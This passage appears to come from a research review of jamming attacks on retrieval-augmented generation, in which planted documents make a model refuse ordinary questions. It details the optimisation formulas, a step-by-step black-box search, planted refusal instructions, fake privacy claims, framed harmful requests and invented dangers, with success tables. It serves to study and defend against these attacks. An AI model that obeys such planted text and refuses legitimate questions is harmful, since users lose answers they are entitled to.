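For each group *C*, the attacker starts with its central question as the opening text *P* and revises it to match the whole group. A language model proposes new words, and the attacker keeps the version with the highest score:

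$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{Q \in C} \text{sim}(E(Q), E(P \oplus S)) + \alpha N(P)$$

*S* is the refusal part, ⊕ joins two texts, *N* measures how natural the text is, and α sets how much weight naturalness gets. The attacker needs access to the retriever's internals for this.

Suo and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.95. Their default score is a dot product, which can exceed 1, so 0.95 doesn't mean "95% similar". The average number of questions each document reaches can be calculated from their results as the recall (ASR divided by inner ASR) times the number of targeted questions, divided by the number of documents. The result is the same for every language model in the study, because the model plays no part in retrieval.

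| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions | 4,232 | 2,995 | 6,070 |
| Documents planted | 785 | 1,468 | 2,498 |
| Recall | 97.9% | 67.7% | 43.1% |
| Questions reached | 4,141 | 2,027 | 2,616 |
| Questions reached per document | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.05 |

Grouping the targeted questions greatly reduces the number of documents an attacker must plant on HotpotQA, but makes little or no difference on the other two datasets. As Suo and colleagues stress, the attack needs less than one document per targeted question on all three datasets, but on MS-MARCO the retriever never returned a planted document for more than half of the targeted questions. With one document per question, recall was 100% on HotpotQA, 94.8% on Natural Questions and 81.0% on MS-MARCO.

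Grouping still blocks more questions per document. Against GPT-3.5, each grouped document blocked about 1.13 questions on Natural Questions and 0.67 on MS-MARCO, compared with 0.69 and 0.45 for documents that copy a single question. An attacker who can add only a few documents might accept grouping's lower coverage, but one who wants to suppress a particular answer would do better to copy the question.

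HotpotQA seems to be an easy dataset for attackers in general. Its questions combine facts from several articles, so perhaps no single genuine document matches a whole question well. Results from HotpotQA alone probably overstate how easily planted documents reach the model.

### Keyword search and rerankers

In TabooRAG, an attack by Li and colleagues, each document opens with a paraphrase of the question rather than a copy and repeats the question's key terms. The attacker doesn't know the real system's documents or retriever, so they test each draft on substitutes. A language model writes four competing documents, two that appear to answer the question and two that are only related to it. A surrogate retriever ranks the draft against these four, and the attacker rejects the draft if three or more of them score higher.

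The method worked almost as well when the surrogate retriever differed from the target's. With Qwen3-32B writing the documents, recall on Natural Questions was 85.2% when the surrogate was Contriever, the target's own retriever, and 83.3% when it was a different model.

Working systems often use more than a dense retriever. Hybrid retrieval combines it with a sparse retriever, here the standard keyword method BM25. A reranker is a second model that reorders the retrieved candidates by relevance before the system picks the final few. Li and colleagues tested both against GPT-5.2. Each table cell gives recall, then ASR.

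| Retrieval | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 82.4% / 76.3% | 70.6% / 68.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| Hybrid | 95.4% / 84.3% | 90.8% / 86.9% | 100% / 98.5% |
| Dense, BGE reranker | 85.2% / 77.8% | 57.5% / 54.9% | 96.9% / 70.8% |
| Dense, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% / 89.8% | 66.7% / 64.7% | 98.5% / 75.4% |
| Hybrid, BGE reranker | 80.6% / 75.9% | 62.7% / 62.1% | 96.9% / 87.7% |
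| Hybrid, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% / 88.9% | 68.6% / 62.7% | 98.5% / 96.9% |

Hybrid retrieval helped the attacker on all three datasets, most likely because the attacker's documents repeat the question's key terms. Adding keyword search to improve answers may therefore make a system easier to block.

The two rerankers had mixed effects. On MS-MARCO, both lowered recall, and adding the BGE reranker to hybrid retrieval cut it from 90.8% to 62.7%. On Natural Questions, the Qwen3 reranker raised recall. On HotpotQA, the BGE reranker barely changed the dense system's recall, yet the ASR fell by almost 24 points. GPT-5.2 may have answered despite the blocking document because the reranker brought in better evidence or changed the order of the documents. Li and colleagues describe their attack as robust to these changes, which is fair for Natural Questions but understates the effect of reranking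 on the other two datasets. Even so, the lowest ASR in the table is 54.9%.

### Reaching the model is not enough

MutedRAG also fails against GPT-5.2 on the other two datasets, as it did on Natural Questions. The table compares MutedRAG with other attacks that Li and colleagues ran with the dense retriever, again giving recall and then ASR.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
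| Shafran and colleagues' attack | 96.3% / 21.5% | 89.5% / 19.5% | 98.5% / 25.2% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% / 5.6% | 81.7% / 2.0% | 100% / 4.6% |
| WDoS | 36.1% / 25.0% | 16.3% / 8.5% | 100% / 87.7% |
| TabooRAG | 82.4% / 76.3% | 70.6% / 68.5% | 100% / 94.5% |

The two attacks that combine the question with a short text have the highest recall on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but GPT-5.2 usually answers anyway. TabooRAG has somewhat lower recall, but its text nearly always causes a refusal once the model reads it. WDoS is limited by low recall on those two datasets, but on HotpotQA its document reaches the model every time and its ASR rises to 87.7%. An attacker who already knows the question can usually get a document retrieved, so the attacks differ mainly in how well their text causes a refusal.

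## Blocking documents built by instruction or by trial-and-error search

In May and June 2024, two research groups showed that a planted document could make a RAG system refuse to answer, which was one of several aims for both groups. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) planted a single document that the retriever returns whenever a question contains a chosen trigger word, such as a brand name. They also aimed to make the system give biased opinions, produce threats and insults, leak retrieved passages, and misuse tools such as email.

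Repeating the trigger word in the document didn't work, because the document never reached the top-k. The researchers instead used the retriever's internals to search for an opening string that makes this quantity as low as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\text{sim}(E(b), E(q_j)) - \text{sim}(E(b), E(q_j \oplus w))\Big]$$

Here *b* is the planted document, *w* is the trigger word, and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are sample questions that don't contain *w*. A low value means the document's vector is close to the vectors of questions containing the word and far from those of the same questions without it. One document can therefore match many questions about, for example, Netflix, however users phrase them.

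A plain command to say "I don't know" was enough to make all four open models in the main test refuse. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this is because RAG systems already tend not to answer when the answer is uncertain. To produce threats and insults, the attackers also had to optimise a second string that overcame the model's safety training. The table averages the results over three trigger words.

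| Model | Refusals without attack | Refusals with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51% | 91% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% | 77% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 83% |

The right-hand column overstates the effect on the two Gemma models, which failed to answer about half the questions even without the attack. For the trigger word "spotify", Gemma 7B's refusals rose only from 57.3% to 66.7%. If every question that failed before the attack also failed after it, the attack blocked just 22% of the questions the model would otherwise have answered. The same kind of document, with no tuning to the model, had success rates of 51–68% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11–25% on GPT-4.

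Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, also tied their documents to trigger words and needed access to the retriever's internals, but they planted ten passages instead of one. Besides blocking answers, they tried to make answers about a chosen subject more negative or positive. To cause refusals, they wrote passages falsely stating that the retrieved material was private, so that the model's training to protect privacy would stop it from answering. On the NQ dataset, Llama-2-7B refused 82.9% of the triggered questions, GPT-4 74.6% and Claude 3 Opus 99.5%. Without the attack, each model refused less than 0.1%.

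This is much closer to triggering a guardrail than Phantom's command was. Xue and colleagues compared it with a plain instruction to ignore the context, which made GPT-4 refuse only 2.38% of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 could ignore the context and still answer from what it had learned in training. With that instruction, its answers were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% with no attack.

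### Three refusals and three ways to cause them

Shafran and colleagues studied only denial of service, which they called jamming. They released the first version of their paper in June 2024 and presented the final one at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Their attacker needs no inside access, unlike the attackers in the two earlier papers. Under their limit of one document per question, BadRAG's claim of privacy was completely ineffective. It seems to work only when planted passages make up most of the text given to the model.

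In the three target responses used by Shafran and colleagues, the system declines to answer because it lacks information, because answering would be unsafe, or because the answer would be false or misleading. They consider such replies stealthy, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call explicit refusals conspicuous and easy to detect.

The researchers built the text that follows the target question in three ways. The simplest is to instruct the model directly to ignore the other documents and reply only with the target response. This is prompt injection, which works only if the model follows instructions in retrieved text.

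In the second method, another model writes the text. Shafran and colleagues took this method from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues), which used it to plant false answers. GPT-4-Turbo receives the question and the target response and writes about 30 words meant to lead a reader from the question to that response. It then tests the text on itself and, if the text doesn't work, tries again up to ten times. The results are fluent and usually contain no instruction. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, for example, GPT-4 wrote that the ownership was complicated and the details often undisclosed.

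The quality of this text depends on the model that writes it. Claude 3 Opus described the hotel's rooms and restaurants instead, which contained nothing to trigger a refusal, and using Claude in place of GPT-4 halved the success rate on average. The writing model sometimes refuses too, as when GPT-4 declined to produce a safety-themed document for a question about why France aided the United States in its war for independence.

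### The search, step by step

The third method, and the paper's main technical contribution, is a black-box search that uses only the system's replies. The attacker starts with 50 exclamation marks after the question and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the 50 token positions at random.
2. Draw 32 replacement tokens at random, favouring those common in ordinary text but leaving out the 100 most common. This gives 32 new drafts, each differing from the current one in a single token.
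3. Put each draft into the knowledge base in turn, ask the target question and record the reply.
4. Keep the draft whose reply is most similar to the target response. If none beats the current draft, keep the current draft.

Write *s* for the 50-token text, *C* for the current text together with its 32 variants, *t* for the target response and $\hat E$ for an embedding model of the attacker's own. Each round then computes

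$$s_{\text{next}} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\; \text{sim}\big(\hat E(G(q, D_{q \oplus c})),\; \hat E(t)\big)$$

where $G(q, D_{q \oplus c})$ is the system's reply when the blocking document is the question followed by *c*. Suppose the current draft's reply has a similarity of 0.40 to the target, and the best of the 32 variants yields 0.47. That variant becomes the new draft. If the next 32 all score below 0.47, nothing changes and the attacker tries another position. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, because each accepted change moves the score upwards.

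The attacker doesn't need to know why a change helped, and the finished text means nothing to a human reader. In tests on a smaller set of questions, about 78% of the 50 starting tokens never changed. Varying the length between 10 and 100 tokens made no consistent difference.

The search ran for at most 1,000 rounds per document. It stopped early if 100 rounds passed without improvement, or as soon as a reply contained "I don't know". Each blocking document took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the system at 32 drafts per round. With a 7B model on two data-centre graphics cards, a round took about 8 seconds and an average document a little over 20 minutes.

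That time applies to a copy of the system that the researchers ran themselves. Against a live service, the attacker would have to edit the document and wait for the system to re-index it before testing each draft. If the service re-indexed once an hour, 5,000 drafts would take about seven months, so the number of trials is a bigger obstacle than the computing time unless the attacker can build a close copy of the target.

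Shafran and colleagues also tested whether seeing the model's word probabilities would help an attacker. They adapted AutoDAN, a method for getting models to break their safety rules, which recombines promising texts instead of changing one token at a time. On 20 questions to Llama-2-7B, success ranged from 30% to 45% for hill climbing and from 35% to 55% for AutoDAN with the question in front. Giving AutoDAN the word probabilities made little difference. Each question accounts for five percentage points, so the test can't show which method is better, but it suggests that an attacker loses little by seeing only text.

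### How often each method worked

The final paper covers six open models and two retrievers, with 100 questions from each of two datasets. The table shows the ASR on NQ with the Contriever retriever. Each cell gives the rates for the missing-information, safety and correctness targets, in that order.

| Model | Direct instruction | Written by GPT-4-Turbo | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% / 80% / 38% | 47% / 32% / 30% | 61% / 68% / 67% |
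| Llama-2-13B | 87% / 61% / 61% | 47% / 25% / 32% | 60% / 56% / 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% / 47% / 55% | 53% / 33% / 39% | 67% / 73% / 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% / 82% / 22% | 28% / 19% / 18% | 45% / 51% / 50% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% / 50% / 50% | 20% / 11% / 8% | 50% / 42% / 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% / 21% / 23% | 29% / 19% / 15% | 34% / 45% / 35% |
| Average | 82% / 57% / 42% | 37% / 23% / 24% | 53% / 56% / 52% |

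Across all datasets and retrievers, the search blocked between 28% and 73% of questions. Shafran and colleagues describe it as worse than direct instructions on NQ but better on MS-MARCO. On MS-MARCO, the search did better for most models when the target was a safety or correctness refusal, but the instruction did better in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and retriever when the target was a refusal citing missing information. The search's main advantage is that it still works on models that ignore planted instructions.

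The first version of the paper used HotpotQA instead of MS-MARCO, with 50 questions per dataset. Shafran and colleagues found success rates for the search of 52–97% on HotpotQA and 30–81% on NQ, which is another sign that HotpotQA makes attacks look more effective than they are.

The search makes documents block more questions than strange text alone does. On a subset of 50 NQ questions with the missing-information target, Shafran and colleagues compared optimised documents with unoptimised ones, which contained the question and the original 50 exclamation marks. The optimised documents blocked 66% of questions for Llama-2-7B, 39% for Vicuna-7B and 47% for Mistral, compared with 22%, 0% and 10% for the unoptimised ones.

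Adding more blocking documents made the attack weaker. With three separately optimised documents for the same question, the success rates fell to 46%, 24% and 28%, although each document worked about equally well alone. The researchers think the documents pull the model in different directions. The search optimised each one alongside four particular genuine documents, and it seems to become much less effective when the documents around it change.

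### Mostly abstention

Direct instructions to plead ignorance worked much better than direct instructions to refuse on safety grounds. For Mistral, the success rate was 82% with the first kind and 21% with the second. Vicuna-7B was the exception, as the safety version worked more often in three of the four combinations of dataset and retriever.

A likely reason is that the operator's prompt already permits "I don't know", so the model readily follows a planted command to give that answer. The prompt doesn't similarly permit a safety refusal to a question about a television series. Even when the model obeys a planted command to refuse on safety grounds, it is following an instruction, which doesn't show that the content triggered its safety training.

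With the black-box search, the target hardly mattered, and the average rates were 53%, 56% and 52%. The stopping rule probably explains part of this. The search ended once "I don't know" appeared, whatever the target, so a search aimed at a safety refusal could end with an abstention and count as a success. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how often the search triggered safety refusals.

Much jamming therefore works by getting the model to abstain rather than by triggering a safety refusal. The exact share is unknown, because a model may also say "I don't know" when it is refusing on safety grounds, as happened in Li and colleagues' tests. But documents built by trial-and-error search are mostly punctuation and stray words, so they contain little that a model would judge harmful. An operator worried about jamming should review the instruction to abstain as well as the guardrails.

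### Weak transfer to other models

If a blocking document worked on many models, an attacker could develop it on a surrogate and avoid thousands of trials on the real system. Shafran and colleagues tested this by moving documents built by the search between systems that differed only in the language model. Among the six open models, success rates ranged from 0% to 19%. Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest to block with another model's documents, at 13–19%.

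Transfer to larger and commercial models was weaker still:

| Target model | Range of success rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5–13% |
| GPT-4o | 1–8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1–9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1–9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1–6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0–8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0–5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2–7% |

The paper calls these rates limited but not negligible, though many may be background noise. Losing one genuine document from the top five can eliminate a similar share of a model's answers, and the GPT-4 judge misclassifies some replies. Without a matching control for the commercial models, a rate of 5% is weak evidence that the text had any effect.

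Texts that get models to break their safety rules often do transfer from one model to another. Shafran and colleagues point out that in those attacks the attacker usually writes most of the prompt, whereas a jamming attacker controls one document out of five. They expect that optimising a document against several models at once would help it transfer, but didn't try it.

They did run the search directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each and only the missing-information target. It blocked three questions for GPT-4o mini, one for GPT-4o and three for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This shows that the search can succeed against such models, but ten questions are too few to show which is most vulnerable. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one out of ten with anything up to about 45%. The tests also didn't cover safety refusals. Li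 and colleagues' later runs on GPT-5.2, with success rates of 20–25%, are a better guide to newer models.

### Are safer models easier to jam?

The paper claims that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming. This is plausible because safety benchmarks reward reluctance to produce unsafe text, and an attacker who wants a refusal can exploit that reluctance. If the claim is right, operators who choose the model with the highest safety score also choose the one most vulnerable to jamming.

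Shafran and colleagues compared their results for Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral 7B with the September 2024 public ranking from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores models on toxicity, privacy, resistance to small changes in wording and other measures. They left out the 13B models because the benchmark had tested compressed versions of them. Llama-2-7B had the best toxicity and overall scores, and it was also the easiest to jam. The other two had similar toxicity scores and, according to the paper, similar resistance to jamming.

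The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and one calculated from only three models would mean very little. Even if safety and vulnerability were unrelated, the safest of three models would be the most vulnerable a third of the time. The match is also imperfect, because Vicuna-7B and Mistral have similar toxicity scores but different blocking rates. Averaged over all targets, datasets and retrievers, the search blocked 46% of questions for Vicuna-7B and 36% for Mistral, compared with 65% for Llama-2-7B. The benchmark also tested a version of Mistral that other developers had trained further, and such training can change how readily a model refuses.

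Shafran and colleagues conclude that safety scores on other benchmarks don't correlate with resistance to jamming. SALAD-Bench, for example, ranks the two Llama-2 models safest, followed by Llama 3, Mistral, and the two Vicuna models. The Llama models were the easiest to jam, but Mistral was harder to jam than the Vicuna models, which rank as less safe.

Llama-2-7B may stop answering more easily than the other models for reasons that have little to do with safety. It stopped answering 22% of questions when the planted text was only the question and a row of harmless exclamation marks. If safety training were the main cause, targeting a safety refusal should also have worked much better on this model than targeting a claim of missing information. The search averaged 67% for safety refusals and 61% for missing information, a small difference that the stopping rule makes hard to interpret.

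The two earlier papers used safety training to explain opposite results. Xue and colleagues attributed Claude 3 Opus's very high refusal rate to better alignment than the other two models had, but they didn't measure alignment. Chaudhari and colleagues thought GPT-4 resisted their attack better than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it had more safety controls. Both could be right, since Xue's attack falsely presented the documents as sensitive and Chaudhari's used a command. Training a model to protect private information may make it easier to block with the first attack, while training it to ignore commands in retrieved text protects it against the second. An overall safety score combines these abilities, so it would predict jamming poorly even if each of them had a strong effect.

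## Harmful requests and false warnings planted in documents

In April 2025, Suo and colleagues published MutedRAG, an attack designed to trigger a model's safety guardrails. BadRAG had already exploited the way models are trained to protect privacy, but MutedRAG plants openly forbidden requests, such as one for help building a bomb, so that the model refuses the planted request and leaves the user's harmless question unanswered.

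### How a planted request replaces the user's question

The attack has four steps:

1. The document opens with a copy of the user's question (or, in the white-box version, with text that matches a group of similar questions), so the retriever returns it.
2. The text that follows diverts the model to a supposed new question, which is the forbidden request.
3. The model takes up the new question and, because of its safety training, refuses to answer it.
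4. The user receives this refusal as the reply to a harmless question.

The forbidden requests come from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories that researchers use to test safety training. For each document, the attacker picks one at random and wraps it in the same wording, so no trial and error is needed. Li and colleagues found that building a MutedRAG document took no model calls, compared with an average of 3,913 for one built by Shafran and colleagues' search.

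According to Suo and colleagues, a forbidden request on its own often fails to trigger a refusal because the model can ignore it and answer the user's question from the other retrieved documents. They give no success rate for unframed requests, but the explanation is plausible because the prompt labels the user's text as the question and the documents as context, so nothing marks a request in the documents as one the model should act on.

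MutedRAG uses an idea from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them as if the site's programmer had written them. A short passage before the forbidden request presents it as the question to answer now. Another passage after the request presents the documents that follow as material for answering it, so even genuine evidence seems to belong to that request.

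The prompt template in these experiments may have helped the attacker. It puts the user's question before the documents, so the model reads the planted request after the real one. A template with the question at the end would reverse this order, but Suo and colleagues report only one template.

### Results on eight models

Suo and colleagues tested the attack on HotpotQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS-MARCO, with five retrieved documents per question. They first discarded the questions that the system couldn't answer even when it wasn't under attack. In the black-box setting, they planted one document for each remaining question.

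For comparison, the researchers adapted PoisonedRAG, an attack Zou and colleagues designed to plant false answers. They had GPT-4 write about 30 words meant to make a model refuse, and put the target question in front of this text, as in MutedRAG. The table shows the black-box attack success rate (ASR) of MutedRAG and then of the adapted PoisonedRAG.

| Model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
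| Llama-2-7B | 97.1% / 75.2% | 68.7% / 63.5% | 58.4% / 43.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 90.9% / 43.5% | 62.7% / 35.5% | 64.6% / 26.4% |
| Gemini (experimental, December 2024) | 91.4% / 23.2% | 51.6% / 11.4% | 48.4% / 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.7% / 22.7% | 68.6% / 11.9% | 44.8% / 10.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% / 1.6% | 25.4% / 3.6% | 24.6% / 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95.4% / 32.4% | 47.5% / 15.9% | 44.5% / 12.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.7% / 8.5% | 41.1% / 3.1% | 43.4% / 6.0% |
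| Vicuna-33B | 64.7% / 42.1% | 32.5% / 32.1% | 25.7% / 19.1% |

MutedRAG did better in every comparison, but its success varied by dataset. It stopped GPT-4 from answering 79.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only about 25% of those from NQ and MS-MARCO. Differences in retrieval explain little of this gap, because even when GPT-4 received a planted document, it failed to answer only 26.8% of the NQ questions and 30.4% of the MS-MARCO questions.

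Suo and colleagues suggest that closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini resist better because they focus on the user's question. The GPT-4 results fit this explanation, but on HotpotQA, Gemini was about as easy to block as the 13B models, and the hardest model to block was Vicuna-33B, which is open.

They attribute low rates, such as GPT-4's on MS-MARCO, to variability in the output, and add that further analysis still found denial-of-service responses. But random variation can't produce a gap of more than 50 points over thousands of questions. If their count missed some refusals, the true rates on NQ and MS-MARCO could be higher, but they give no corrected figures.

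### Why HotpotQA is so different

Even without an attack, the system failed to answer 42.8% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with about 13% on each of the other datasets. The paper rightly excludes these questions, but it reports only one count of unanswered questions per dataset for all eight models and doesn't say which model produced it. Some models may therefore have been unable to answer some of the remaining questions even without an attack, which would inflate the attack's measured success rate against them.

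Like MutedRAG's documents, PoisonedRAG's opened with the question and displaced genuine evidence, and they reached the top five just as often on HotpotQA. Yet GPT-4 left only 1.6% of the questions unanswered with PoisonedRAG, compared with 79.3% with MutedRAG, so earlier failures and lost evidence can explain very little of the MutedRAG figure. They could explain much more of it for Llama-2-7B, which left 75.2% unanswered with PoisonedRAG and 97.1% with MutedRAG.

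The other documents in the prompt seem to strongly affect whether the attack succeeds. Suo and colleagues tested three retrievers on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, all of which nearly always returned a planted document. The attack success rate was 94.7% with Contriever, 77.3% with ANCE and 63.5% with a version of Contriever trained further on MS-MARCO. Because the planted text was the same, the difference probably comes from the documents around it or their order. A retriever that finds clearer evidence may help the model keep to the user's question.

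Some of the surrounding documents may also have been planted. The researchers appear to have added all 4,232 HotpotQA documents at once, and many HotpotQA questions are similar enough for a document written for one to match another. The top five documents retrieved for a question could then contain several forbidden requests. This would fit their finding that the attack on HotpotQA became more successful when the system retrieved more documents. But this is a guess, because they don't report how many planted documents the system retrieved for each question.

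### An uneven comparison

This comparison put PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues normally plant five documents per question, enough to fill the top five results, and found that success rises with the number planted until that number reaches *k*. Suo and colleagues gave PoisonedRAG only one document per question, to match MutedRAG.

Li and colleagues later tested an adapted PoisonedRAG with all five documents. Against GPT-5.2, it blocked 42.8% of questions on NQ, 29.4% on MS-MARCO and 43.1% on HotpotQA, far more than MutedRAG did with one document. An operator who relied on the original comparison would therefore underestimate PoisonedRAG, at least where an attacker can plant several documents.

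The two attacks differ in more than the harmful request. In one of Suo and colleagues' examples, the PoisonedRAG text says that the number of countries where a company operates isn't public. It contains no harmful request or instruction to change the subject. MutedRAG adds both, so we can't tell from the gap between 1.6% and 79.3% which of them stopped GPT-4 from answering.

Planted instructions can be very effective even without harmful content. As a baseline for PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues planted documents containing only instructions to give a chosen wrong answer. With five such documents per question, PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave that answer to 93% of HotpotQA questions, 62% of NQ questions and 71% of MS-MARCO questions.

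### A false warning about the evidence

The WDoS ("white denial of service") attack in Li and colleagues' comparisons comes from *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark of four kinds of attack on RAG systems. The attack uses a document that imitates a safety warning and falsely claims that the retrieved evidence is distorted and that the system should therefore refuse to answer.

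The first part of the warning repeats the user's question so that the retriever selects the text. The second instructs any filter between the retriever and the model to keep the warning intact, and the third instructs the model to refuse. Liang and colleagues argue that filters and models are less likely to discard such a text because a safety warning seems well-intentioned and urgent.

The test was built from Chinese news articles published in August and September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, wrote questions about politics, finance, technology, culture and military affairs, and eight supporting passages for each. After people checked the results, 100 questions remained. By default, the system used only two passages per question, and one of them was the false warning.

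The next table shows how often each model gave the refusal the attacker wanted. These rates are 100% minus the failure rates in the paper. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a reader could use the response to tell true statements about the news from false ones.

| Model | Attack success | Usefulness of response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.17 |
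| DeepSeek | 83% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 14B | 71% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 7B | 43% | 0.26 |
| Baichuan 13B | 0% | 0.72 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 0% | 0.51 |

GPT-4's two results are hard to reconcile, because its usefulness score could hardly have reached 0.48 if 84% of its responses had been bare refusals. Liang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when they found refusal wording in the response, so GPT-4 may often have repeated that wording and still reported some of the news. The 84% may therefore overstate how often a user would have learned nothing. Conversely, ChatGLM 6B never gave the planted refusal, but its responses were only slightly more useful than GPT-4's.

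Liang and colleagues conclude that lighter models are safer than stronger ones, perhaps because stronger models are more sensitive to such attacks. Weaker models may also be safer because they are worse at following instructions, including the attacker's.

The warning survived a filter in which a model dropped passages that didn't help answer the question. A compressor, which summarised the useful parts of the passages, usually removed it. The attack worked best when the researchers inserted the warning after the filter and worst when they put it in the knowledge base, which is normally the only place an outsider can reach.

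*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, lists the small sample and the restriction to Chinese as SafeRAG's limitations. SafeRAG's small collection is at least as serious a problem. With eight genuine passages and one warning per question, the collection held at most 900 texts for this attack, so each warning had few competitors. In Li and colleagues' tests with full-sized collections, the retriever usually missed the warning on NQ and MS-MARCO.

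### Obedience or a triggered guardrail?

Both attacks contain instructions, which makes their success hard to interpret. WDoS includes a direct instruction to refuse, so a model can comply without judging anything to be harmful. MutedRAG is less direct, because the model must obey an instruction in a document to switch to a different question before its safety training can lead it to refuse. That first step makes the attack a form of prompt injection.

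MutedRAG could also prevent an answer without triggering any guardrail. The retrieved documents don't explain how to build a bomb, so a model that follows the planted request may reply "I don't know". That reply also counts as a success, so the results don't distinguish it from a safety refusal.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying the request and the framing independently. The harmless version would need a request that the documents can't answer either, such as one for an obscure recipe. All versions should have similar lengths and reach the model equally often. The researchers would then count how often the user's own question goes unanswered. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

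| Planted text | User's question unanswered |
|---|---|
| Harmless request, no framing | 2% |
| Harmful request, no framing | 5% |
| Harmless request with framing | 60% |
| Harmful request with framing | 80% |

If a harmless planted request blocked 60% of the questions and a harmful one with the same framing blocked 80%, most of the damage would come from the model following planted instructions, and weakening its safety training would do little to prevent it. If the harmless request blocked only 5%, the harmful content would account for nearly all of the effect. Neither Suo and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report such a comparison.

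Researchers could also remove the model's refusal direction. If the attack still worked, the guardrail couldn't be the main cause. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal and showed that strengthening one or the other can push a model's reply in opposite directions. Their method could show whether the model represents MutedRAG's planted request as harmful, even when it answers the user.

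Li and colleagues ran a related test on five open models. For each, they computed a refusal direction and found the point along it that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, many prompts with a MutedRAG or WDoS document scored near or beyond that point. In more capable models, the scores shifted towards the harmless side.

MutedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA also fell, from 68.4% on Llama 3 8B to between 9% and 21% on the other four models, as expected if those models mostly ignored the planted request. But WDoS still blocked at least 97% of the questions on those four. This suggests that the models were following the document's instruction to refuse, and that the mechanism that rejects harmful requests played little part.

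The evidence is indirect because the paper compares the overall spread of scores without matching each score to the model's reply. The refusal direction also came from requests without documents. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so a refusal caused by instructions in a document might not show up clearly along this one.

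## Fluent documents that invent a danger or a dispute

MutedRAG and WDoS both contain instructions, which a filter can look for and a model can learn to ignore. TabooRAG, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026 and later revised, uses none. Its documents read like news reports, encyclopedia entries or legal notices, and present the subject of the question as dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted, so the model refuses by its own criteria. Another attack, DEJA, invents a dispute instead of a danger, and the model replies at length without committing to an answer.

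### Making an ordinary question look forbidden

TabooRAG uses three kinds of invented risk: physical harm, social bias and legal trouble. For a question about which tea brands are safe, the planted document described investigations into contaminated and counterfeit tea, and claimed that lists of safe brands had put people in hospital. The model replied that it couldn't reliably name any brand. For a question about family life among Africans, the document claimed that such summaries were helping people to discriminate in housing and employment, and the model declined to repeat stereotypes. For a question about who wrote Britney Spears's debut single, the document linked the songwriter's name to a harassment campaign and mentioned advisories against repeating it. The model replied that it was following those advisories.

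Most of the 600 test questions had nothing to do with safety. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify them, and it rated 508 (84.7%) as far from any risk. MS-MARCO had the largest share of questions close to a sensitive subject, at 32%, because it contains many health searches.

The kind of risk that works depends on the question. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents, risks of physical harm accounted for more of the successful attacks on MS-MARCO, which has many how-to questions. Legal and privacy risks worked more often on HotpotQA, where most questions are about particular people, places or things.

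### Drafting against a stand-in system

The attacker tests every draft on surrogates and plants only the finished document:

1. The attacker looks up strategies that worked for similar questions, and a language model, GPT-5.2 by default, drafts a document of about 100 words.
2. The draft goes through the ranking check against four simulated competitors. This check comes first because it costs much less than generating an answer.
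3. If the draft ranks high enough, a surrogate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 by default, answers the question from all five documents. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal.
4. After a failure, the writing model receives the reason, its two most recent attempts and a list of strategies that have already failed. It then tries again, up to 20 times, and questions that still fail get a second round.
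5. After a success, the attacker saves the strategy for later questions and plants the document.

The saved strategies raised the share of NQ questions that the surrogate refused after two rounds from 73.5% to 98.0%, and reduced the average number of attempts from 18.8 to 7.3. On GPT-5.2, they raised the ASR from 46.3% to 76.3%. This increase is larger than the one on the surrogate, so proven strategies may also transfer better than new ones. A fixed set of 20 strategies was enough for an ASR of 74.1%.

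Less capable writing models can also use these strategies. When Li and colleagues gave five such models a collection of strategies that GPT-5.2 had built on HotpotQA, the models' success rates on NQ rose by 8 to 14 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the highest rate, 74.1%.

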